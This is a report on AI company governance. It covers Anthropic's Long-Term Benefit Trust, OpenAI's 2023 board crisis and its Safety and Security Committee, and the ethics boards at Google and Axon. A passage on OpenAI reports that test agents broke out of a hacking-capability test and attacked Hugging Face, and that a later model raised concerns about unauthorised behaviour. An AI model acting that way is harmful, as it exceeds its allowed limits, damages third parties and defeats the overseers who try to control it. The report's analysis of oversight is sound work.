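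According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the founders' share decides the other three. Four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote their share. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share ceases to exist after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the joint company, but the Trust's share has no expiry date. The founders' control should therefore end eventually, and the Trust's could outlast it by decades.

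Anthropic has also planned for the period after the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board will then split into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Companies once widely used this structure to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to wait through more than one election to replace most of the board.

The Trust's power over the board is meant to make the board independent of management. It also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee, the body that normally vets board candidates. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

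Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus on 26 October 2026, about three years after it announced the Trust. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders can enforce the agreement in court only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of a defined set of voting shares for a year and keep that stake until the case ends. The defined set excludes the founders' special share and any shares that belong to trustees.

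Few investors could afford this. Anthropic put about 847 million shares, roughly 5% of the company, into its public benefit fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion. If only half of those counted towards the threshold, the necessary stake at the offering price would cost:

17 billion × 50% × 10% × $83 ≈ $70 billion

Investors who first bought shares in the November offering cannot meet the one-year condition before November 2027. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' joint company have separate rights to enforce the agreement. If the trustees neglected their duties in a way that suited management, the parties best placed to sue them would be management, the founders and the trustees themselves.

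### What the Trust can do about a dangerous launch

The Trust can't simply forbid a launch. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic, in its prospectus, denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the Trust could stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the Trust acts mainly through other people.

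Trustees can ask for test results, give advice, and elect directors who take the danger seriously. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, at least under the charter in force just before the IPO. This notice would give the trustees time to speak to the directors they elected.

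The board's own role in a launch is not entirely clear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. A majority of directors can dismiss a chief executive, so they can probably get their way on any single release, but they would have to find out in time and be willing to start a very public fight.

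The Trust does have one direct veto. Sharma explains that under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds relatively little to the risk other companies' models already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

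This veto is well placed, because a company in a race will be tempted to argue that its rivals would do the same thing anyway. But Anthropic can avoid the veto fairly easily, because it writes the report and can rest its case mainly on something else, such as the strength of its safeguards. The veto is also less secure than the Trust's right to elect directors, because it belongs to a policy that the company has rewritten before.

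### A dispute over the fourth seat

Sharma reports that one of the Trust's seats has additional approval requirements, which matters because the Trust has a majority of only one.

Suppose management wants to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, and the question reaches the board. If all four of the Trust's directors vote for a delay, they win four to three. But directors have to use their own judgement, and if one of the four comes to agree with management after months of friendly meetings, the board votes four to three for release.

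Suppose the trustees decide to replace that director. If she holds one of their three ordinary seats, they can remove her, elect somebody else and win the next vote. If she holds the seat with extra conditions, they need another party to approve her replacement. Without that approval, she may keep her seat, and management wins again by four to three, or the seat may stand empty, which leaves three votes on each side. Before the flotation, according to loops, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, management wins the tied vote too.

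On its own, the Trust can count on choosing three of the seven directors. To win a vote against management, it also needs an acceptable fourth candidate or the support of one of the directors the founders elect.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so employees could decide a dispute between the founders and the Trust. The employees' independence is in doubt, because most of them own shares and work for the founders every day. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, most of the staff took his side.

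Anthropic's employees might do better. Some joined to make AI safer, and many have doubts about releasing the strongest models. They also know more about those models than any trustee does, and could refuse to help the founders. A secret ballot would make refusing easier, since nobody would have to oppose their manager openly. But a staff vote protects the Trust only if most employees have not been co-opted.

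### Trustees and directors since 2023

The Trust was slow to use its powers. An earlier version of it was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, whom the Trust chose, joined the board only around May 2024. He left in May 2026. Two trustees left early. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

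The Trust then operated for a long time with three of its five members. In the forum discussion *The Time article is materially wrong about a bunch of stuff*, a commenter found the delays somewhat concerning. As the commenter understood it, the Trust could have chosen a majority of the board for almost a year but had not. An unfilled seat gives the trustees no vote, and they might not have time to fill it in an emergency, though they may have been satisfied with the existing directors.

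On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. The majority came well over a year before the deadline. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, had trouble accounting for it, because Anthropic had not said in February that the Trust appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Kingston first supposed that the Trust had appointed him, then thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as one of the Trust's directors. If so, the Trust's majority depended on a senior executive. By October, loops listed Amodei among the directors whom ordinary shareholders elected and Liddell among the Trust's, though Liddell's listing was an inference.

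The majority lasted 38 days on either count. Kreps resigned on 22 May, apparently because of a conflict of interest. That left three directors from the Trust and three others, and the chief executive could break any tie. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, while Anthropic was preparing for the largest financial event in its history.

The Trust was short of trustees in the same period. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that two of the five seats were open before Stubbs joined in October. When Anthropic amended its charter in September, the Trust had three trustees and had appointed half the directors. This timing doesn't show that anyone took advantage of the vacancies, but the Trust could have prevented them by choosing replacements sooner.

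The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. Three of the first five came from global health or charities, and the other two, Matheny and Christiano, came from AI safety. The current four are Shah, Stubbs, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Christiano has joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trustees were well equipped to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to consider the danger of losing control of AI. Bernanke had, though, endorsed a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

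Outsiders such as a retired central banker and a Harvard physicist have reputations that don't depend on the AI industry, and few of their friends are likely to work at Anthropic. They are therefore less exposed than most AI researchers to the social pressures that James Thomson described in the White House. But if a test suggested that a model had learned to hide its intentions, and the company's scientists said the result was harmless, a trustee with technical experience could read the data and disagree. Trustees without that experience would have to find an expert they trust, and many of the best experts work for Anthropic or its competitors.

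The Trust could fill its fifth seat with someone who understands alignment and does not want to work for an AI company. That trustee could not outvote the other four, but could alert them to reasons for concern.

### From trustee to executive

That fifth seat is empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026. He had helped oversee Anthropic as a trustee, and he left to work for its management as the company's first chief global affairs officer.

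Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested because they own no shares, but a trustee may still hope for a job at the company. Suppose a trustee thinks there is a one in five chance that the company will offer her a post worth $10 million more than her alternatives. If defying the chief executive would end that chance, it would cost her $2 million on average. She has the same kind of conflict of interest as an employee with shares, but ownership records don't show it.

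Nothing in Kahn's account suggests that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee, and he may have thought he could do more good inside the company. To judge how serious his conflict of interest was, outsiders would need to know when he and Anthropic began discussing the job and which Trust decisions he took part in after that. The conflict would have been short if he withdrew from the Trust's work as soon as the subject came up, but serious if he kept voting during months of discussions.

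The move may influence future trustees more than it influenced him, because they now know that a seat on the Trust can lead to a senior post at one of the most valuable companies in the world. Matheny, by contrast, gave up his seat to avoid a potential conflict of interest.

A cooling-off rule would bar trustees from working for Anthropic for a fixed time after they leave. If the Trust had one in August, it did not stop Cuéllar from going straight to the company. A two-year ban would make the prospect of a job there much less tempting, and would be a small sacrifice for trustees who already have successful careers elsewhere. It might deter a few good candidates and would occasionally deprive Anthropic of a useful recruit, but those drawbacks seem acceptable for a body whose main qualification is its independence.

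### The policy rewrite and the flotation

The Trust had two obvious occasions to resist management in 2026. In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove its promise to pause. In the autumn, it gave its founders a majority of general votes and sold shares to the public. The Trust is not publicly known to have objected to either decision.

The directors appointed by the Trust could not have outvoted the rest of the board in February, because they became a majority only in April. If the commenter who complained about delays was right, the trustees could have secured that majority earlier but chose not to. Even without it, the trustees could have argued against the rewrite in private, or resigned and explained why. They may have agreed with the rewrite, since Anthropic's reasons for it were defensible. Afterward, the company gave the Trust a role in outside reviews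 of its risk reports, which may have been a concession to the trustees or management's own idea.

The flotation also affected the Trust's position. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' new class of shares. The Trust kept the right to elect most of the board, but by the end of October one of its four seats needed additional approval. A description by loops of the charter in force in early October had listed the four seats without mentioning any such condition.

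This appears to weaken the Trust, but the condition may not be new. Loops had noticed signs of a separate voting agreement, then private, that might already have restricted the Trust's choices. If the condition was new, the flotation weakened the Trust, which kept its formal majority but could no longer be certain of being able to use it. If the condition was old, the Trust kept its powers over the board largely intact, although the founders now have much stronger voting rights.

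### The case for the Trust

The Trust's defenders can point out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could turn down a takeover, or hold back a profitable model, and defend the decision in court. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives a contrasting example, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to control a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because he had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

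That protection comes from Anthropic's legal form, which it would keep without the Trust. The Trust adds job security, because shareholders who dislike a cautious decision can't vote out the directors who made it if the trustees approve. In a company without such a body, directors who are legally free to consider the public might still fear being voted out.

Another advantage is that investors can't replace the board after a bad quarter, because the founders and the Trust between them choose every director. Anthropic can also afford a delay. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Losing all of that, which is far more than a single delayed model would normally cost, would use up about 13% of the $131 billion it has on hand. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so a very long pause would be harder to finance, but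 a shortage of money would be a poor excuse for refusing a 90-day delay.

Still, patient control mainly protects Anthropic's leaders from investors, which helps if the leaders want to be careful and the investors are in a hurry. But if the leaders have been co-opted, it helps them stay in charge, and only the Trust's power over management then benefits the public.

A defender could add that a good board rarely needs to overrule anyone. Executives may never propose a reckless plan if they know the trustees would object. Trustees could also prevent many mistakes by choosing sensible directors and giving sound advice. Anthropic did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary business, and designed it for extreme events that may not have happened yet.

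### The case against it

Critics complained for years about the Trust's secrecy. In early October, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who governs such capable AI. Anthropic published it less than three weeks later. Publication resolved much of the complaint, but it came only when the company was about to sell shares to the public. For most of the Trust's existence, outsiders had to rely on descriptions by Anthropic and its lawyers.

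Publishing the agreement has not made the trustees' work visible. Anthropic now reports annually on progress towards its mission, and its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the Trust. This gives the trustees a regular opportunity to disagree in public. However, Anthropic chooses the report's goals and how to measure them, so trustees who comment only on those goals may overlook a danger that the company left out.

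The power to override the Trust is a more lasting problem, though it is easy to exaggerate. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties, so no single executive can abolish the Trust. Some way of correcting the trustees is also reasonable, since five people who choose their own successors could become foolish or corrupt. But it would be safer to give that power to people who gain nothing from a launch. The founders own billions of dollars of ordinary shares even after their charitable pledge, and many employees are rich because of their shares.

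The trustees' character matters because few people can make them act. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The founders probably chose people they respected, and people tend to respect those who share their outlook. An honest trustee with the same assumptions as the chief executive might see no reason to object until it was too late.

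The most serious criticism is that the Trust is not publicly known to have refused anything management wanted. Management may have behaved well, or private persuasion may have worked, but we would also expect this record if the trustees had little influence. Executives could consult the trustees regularly, thank them for their views and carry on as before, as the Johnson administration did with George Ball.

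### Surviving a flotation and overruling management

Anthropic went public with the Trust still in place, which is an achievement. It could have chosen an ordinary board or founder control alone, as many technology companies do. Investors bought the shares even though the Trust, an unusual body, elects most of the directors. Other AI companies can no longer easily claim that a structure like this would make it impossible to raise money from the public.

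The flotation was a mild test of the Trust, however. No major investor is known to have demanded its removal, and it did not obviously lower the price, since the shares rose on their first day of trading. The founders also had little reason to oppose the Trust in the flotation, because its seats and their special share both keep control away from outside investors.

The Trust is untested as a check on Anthropic's leaders. To overrule management, the trustees would have to tell founders they know that they were wrong about something worth billions of dollars. One of those founders is the chief executive, whom the trustees must consult about every new trustee. The trustees would also have to act without the support of shareholders, and possibly against the wishes of the staff.

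Listing has made such a conflict more likely. The share price now reacts to delays within minutes, and employees can watch their wealth change during a meeting about safety tests. The first real test might be a model that the chief executive wants to release and the Trust's directors want to hold back, or a risk report that the trustees decline to approve. Outsiders might not recognise a dispute that was settled privately, since they might see only a model released a few weeks late if the trustees won, or on time if they lost.

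## Independent boards under pressure: OpenAI and earlier cases

Anthropic's trustees are not publicly known to have overruled management. OpenAI's directors did so in November 2023, when they dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. They had full legal power to dismiss him, and most of them had no financial interest in the company. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board.

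### The board and its rules

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that depended on donations. By 2019 it had raised $130 million of the $1 billion it wanted, so it created a for-profit arm that could take money from investors. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, explained in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, that the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole enterprise. OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for Microsoft, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. It warned investors that the for-profit arm might never make a profit, and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

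In November 2023, three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI. They were Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three, who held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. Under OpenAI's rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the for-profit arm, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

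On paper this was a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's Trust, whose members can act against a chief executive only through the directors they elect. But OpenAI's directors had few resources of their own, and the outside directors served part-time. The nonprofit reported about $19 million in assets for 2022. Its employees had moved to the for-profit arm, which Chan Loui thought left few people to stand up for the nonprofit. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 without being replaced, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

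### Five days in November

Sutskever supplied much of the case against Altman. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors but not to the rest of the board. On Friday 17 November 2023, he and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

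Sutskever had expected the staff to be indifferent, according to Gizmodo, but several senior people walked out immediately. The directors talked to Altman about returning, then appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. They also explored a merger with Anthropic that could have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies. Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, according to Drew's report for The Information on Sutskever's deposition.

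On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at his company. OpenAI's staff then threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed, and Gizmodo put the final number at 738. The signers told the directors that the board lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

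The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire any OpenAI employee at matching pay. Many employees also had money at stake because the dismissal put a sale of their shares in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Chan Loui explains the letter by saying that the employees "all have an interest in the for-profit".

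The share sale can't be the only reason employees signed the letter. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them no reason to think he had done anything seriously wrong. An employee with doubts would also have found it awkward to be one of the few who didn't sign. Nobody can say how many would have signed without the share sale, or if they had read Sutskever's memo first.

Late on 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. According to an assessment quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Nadella was instrumental in Altman's return and in the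 choice of the new directors.

The board gave way even though it kept its legal power. Altman said in court that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successor. The directors could have refused to resign, but they might then have controlled a company with almost no employees. According to California Insider, Altman said in an interview discussed at the trial that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure.

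### The directors' reasons

Jurors in Musk's lawsuit heard from both Toner and McCauley in 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. She said doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the for-profit arm, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Toner had earlier said on a podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

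These are complaints about information. A director who doesn't know that a product is about to launch can't ask whether it is safe, and her vote gives her little control over the launch. Dismissing the chief executive was drastic, but the part-time directors no longer trusted him and had no staff of their own to check what he said.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings. The firm concluded that the previous directors had acted within their authority when they dismissed Altman, but that his conduct did not require them to remove him. It traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully, or letting Altman respond. The new board expressed confidence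 in Altman and restored him to his seat on the board.

OpenAI released only a summary of the investigation, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. If the summary is right about the cause, the crisis tested whether directors could remove a chief executive they no longer trusted, not whether they could stop a dangerous model. They would probably need to be able to remove him, however, if he ever insisted on releasing such a model.

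Many people who sympathised with the directors still blamed them for failing to explain themselves. Wiblin wrote in his summary of the interview that they lost their seats after "failing to adequately explain their rationale". They had some reasons to stay quiet, since colleagues had given them evidence in confidence and a detailed accusation could have led to a lawsuit. Toner has said they kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them.

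But this argument for secrecy applied only until the vote. Afterwards the staff had one vague sentence from the board, while Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning employees to tell them, in McCauley's account, that there had been "an evil coup". The directors could have prepared a statement with a few examples that did not identify their sources, and found an interim chief executive who supported the decision. They could also have waited a few weeks for the share sale to go through, since employees who already had their money would have had less to lose by siding with the board.

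Musk's lawsuit did not reverse any of this. He claimed that, to enrich themselves, OpenAI's leaders had let the for-profit arm overshadow the nonprofit's mission. In May 2026 the jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the trial produced the best evidence so far about the committee that now oversees safety at OpenAI.

### The Safety and Security Committee

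OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, left the company. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead the committee, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent of management, and Altman stepped down from it. OpenAI named Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

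OpenAI was also planning to free the for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. American states supervise charities, and the nonprofit's legal beneficiary was all of humanity, which can't go to court to protect its own interests. Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

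The restructuring went through in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained a list of commitments. The most important ones appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

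- Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
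- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to giving up its right to appoint directors.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes similar terms and adds that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.

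The old board could overrule management on anything, whereas the Foundation now controls only decisions about safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan. The coalition adds that someone other than the Foundation could also remove a director who sided with the Foundation, though only the Foundation could appoint the replacement.

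The new arrangement's one big advantage over the old one is that somebody outside the company can enforce it. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. The directors could give up everything in one weekend in 2023, but now they would have to notify California first.

However, California has an economic interest in keeping OpenAI in the state, which may make its attorney general hesitate to sue the company. The agreement also requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, and several of its opening paragraphs are about jobs and tax revenue. OpenAI has also not published the contract that sets out the approval right, or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the committee can block.

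### Two delays

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He also said that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model by asking for information or data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back (transcript quoted in the September 2026 update of Not For Private Gain, 2026).

Kolter was under oath, but he did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. By his account, nobody resisted the committee's requests. The committee may have had great authority, or the delays it asked for may have mattered little to the company. Its power to stop a release is therefore still untested.

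The break-out by OpenAI's models that summer was a harder case. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that about 700 AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain describes several missed chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company fixed it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made it public.

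It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its remit covers how OpenAI develops and releases models, but it has mostly worked through final reviews before a release, and these models did their damage before that stage. The committee will need another way to learn about experiments while they are going wrong, including at weekends.

Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI's safety staff work for the company. Kolter told the court that there are about 200 of them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has anyone whose job is to help the committee oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation makes grants. The company can also reorganise the teams that the committee relies on. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness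 team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The committee's next decision was probably its hardest. In a preliminary assessment, OpenAI had found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Preparedness Framework's "critical" level for hacking. The company had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. By the time of the coalition's September update, OpenAI had announced new safeguards but had not updated the framework. It released Astra in early September anyway. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. The report adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents. The committee may have had good evidence that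 the new safeguards were enough, but it has not explained its decision.

Later that month OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers and doesn't mention the committee. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown. The committee may have played a part, but no evidence shows that it did.

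### Who sits on it now

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. The Foundation announced that he would also attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, so he can interpret a worrying test result himself. On joining, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He seems unlikely to have been chosen to agree with management, though George Ball's colleagues also valued having a known dissenter in the room.

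Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation its second director who stays off the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners. Two of them joined in July: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Both companies are OpenAI customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027. The campaigners also point to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally own equity.

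The old rule about financial stakes would have missed most of these connections because it covered only stakes in OpenAI itself. A director who runs one of OpenAI's customers, or owns part of one of its suppliers, can own no OpenAI shares and still benefit when OpenAI grows. The 2025 agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the board itself decide who qualifies.

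The committee also depends on staff who are willing to share information with it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms as they then stood. One of them had been talking with board members and senior executives about limits on AI systems that people can't monitor. The three warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't yet judge who is right about the dismissals, but if the warning is accurate, the committee will hear less from the people who see problems first.

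### Google, Axon and DeepMind

Other technology companies have tried weaker forms of outside oversight. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI, which was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, so there was no test of whether the company would have followed its advice.

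Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted much longer. In 2019 the company took the board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. This was a real success, though the technology was then too unreliable to be worth much to Axon. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine members resigned in early June, and Axon paused the project.

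The board's advice was no longer a constraint once the chief executive badly wanted something. The members' resignations may have achieved more than their vote by drawing attention to an already unpopular plan, but they could resign only once.

DeepMind's founders tried to secure independence from inside a larger company. When Google bought the British AI laboratory in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never announced its members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control a very powerful AI. They had already sold the company, so they could not force Google to agree. According to The Wall Street Journal, Google ended the talks in 2021 and left ethical oversight to a council made up mostly of its own senior executives. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

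### Power on paper and in practice

| Case | Legal power | Information | Staff support | Options besides resigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Could dismiss the chief executive | Relied on the chief executive and on a confidential memo | Nearly all staff demanded its resignation | Many in law, few after the staff letter |
| OpenAI's committee, 2026 | Can halt a release | Company briefings; the chair attends company board meetings | Unknown | Request data or delay a model |
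| Google's council, 2019 | None | Never met | Over 2,000 staff opposed one member | None |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | None | Heard about the school plan shortly before the public did | Unknown | Vote and publish advice |
| DeepMind's founders, to 2021 | None over Google | Knew their own research well | Never put to a public test | Keep negotiating |

OpenAI's crisis shows that directors who own no shares and have the legal right to dismiss the chief executive can still lose. But we can't estimate from five cases how often independent oversight fails, because a board's quiet successes rarely reach the news. The cases also differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of any one difference.

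Legal power still matters. Axon's advisers had good information and a clear majority, but the chief executive could ignore them because they had no legal power. OpenAI's directors did have it, and they at least forced a crisis that ended with an investigation and some changes to the board.

Staff support for management probably made the biggest difference in 2023, but next time staff could side with the committee. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 letter calling for tools to pace AI development. If the committee blocked a model that many of OpenAI's own engineers considered unsafe, management would struggle to organise a revolt. The committee would have to give those engineers its reasons quickly, which the directors failed to do in 2023.

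Delaying a product would also require a smaller sacrifice from employees than dismissing the chief executive. If an employee owns $2 million of shares and a three-month delay lowers their value by 3%, she loses $60,000. In 2023, OpenAI employees could reasonably fear that their shares would become worthless. A delay also doesn't force anyone to leave, so there is no ousted chief executive for Microsoft to hire. A board that can delay one product is therefore more likely to use its power, and to stay in place afterwards, than a board that can only dismiss the chief executive.

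## Whistleblower protection: what SB 53 and other laws cover, and how whistleblowers fare

A board can't delay a dangerous model unless someone tells it about the danger, and the people who know most are employees the company can fire. But most whistleblower laws were written to address fraud and other crimes, and a company that trains a model it can't control may not be breaking any law.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained about this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't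 illegal yet.

The letter asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made parts of the first two requests law, but it does not protect employees who go public.

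### What the statute protects

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the fullest legal analysis of these provisions, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Anthropic's newest models have very probably passed the computing threshold too, and its revenue is now far above $500 million.

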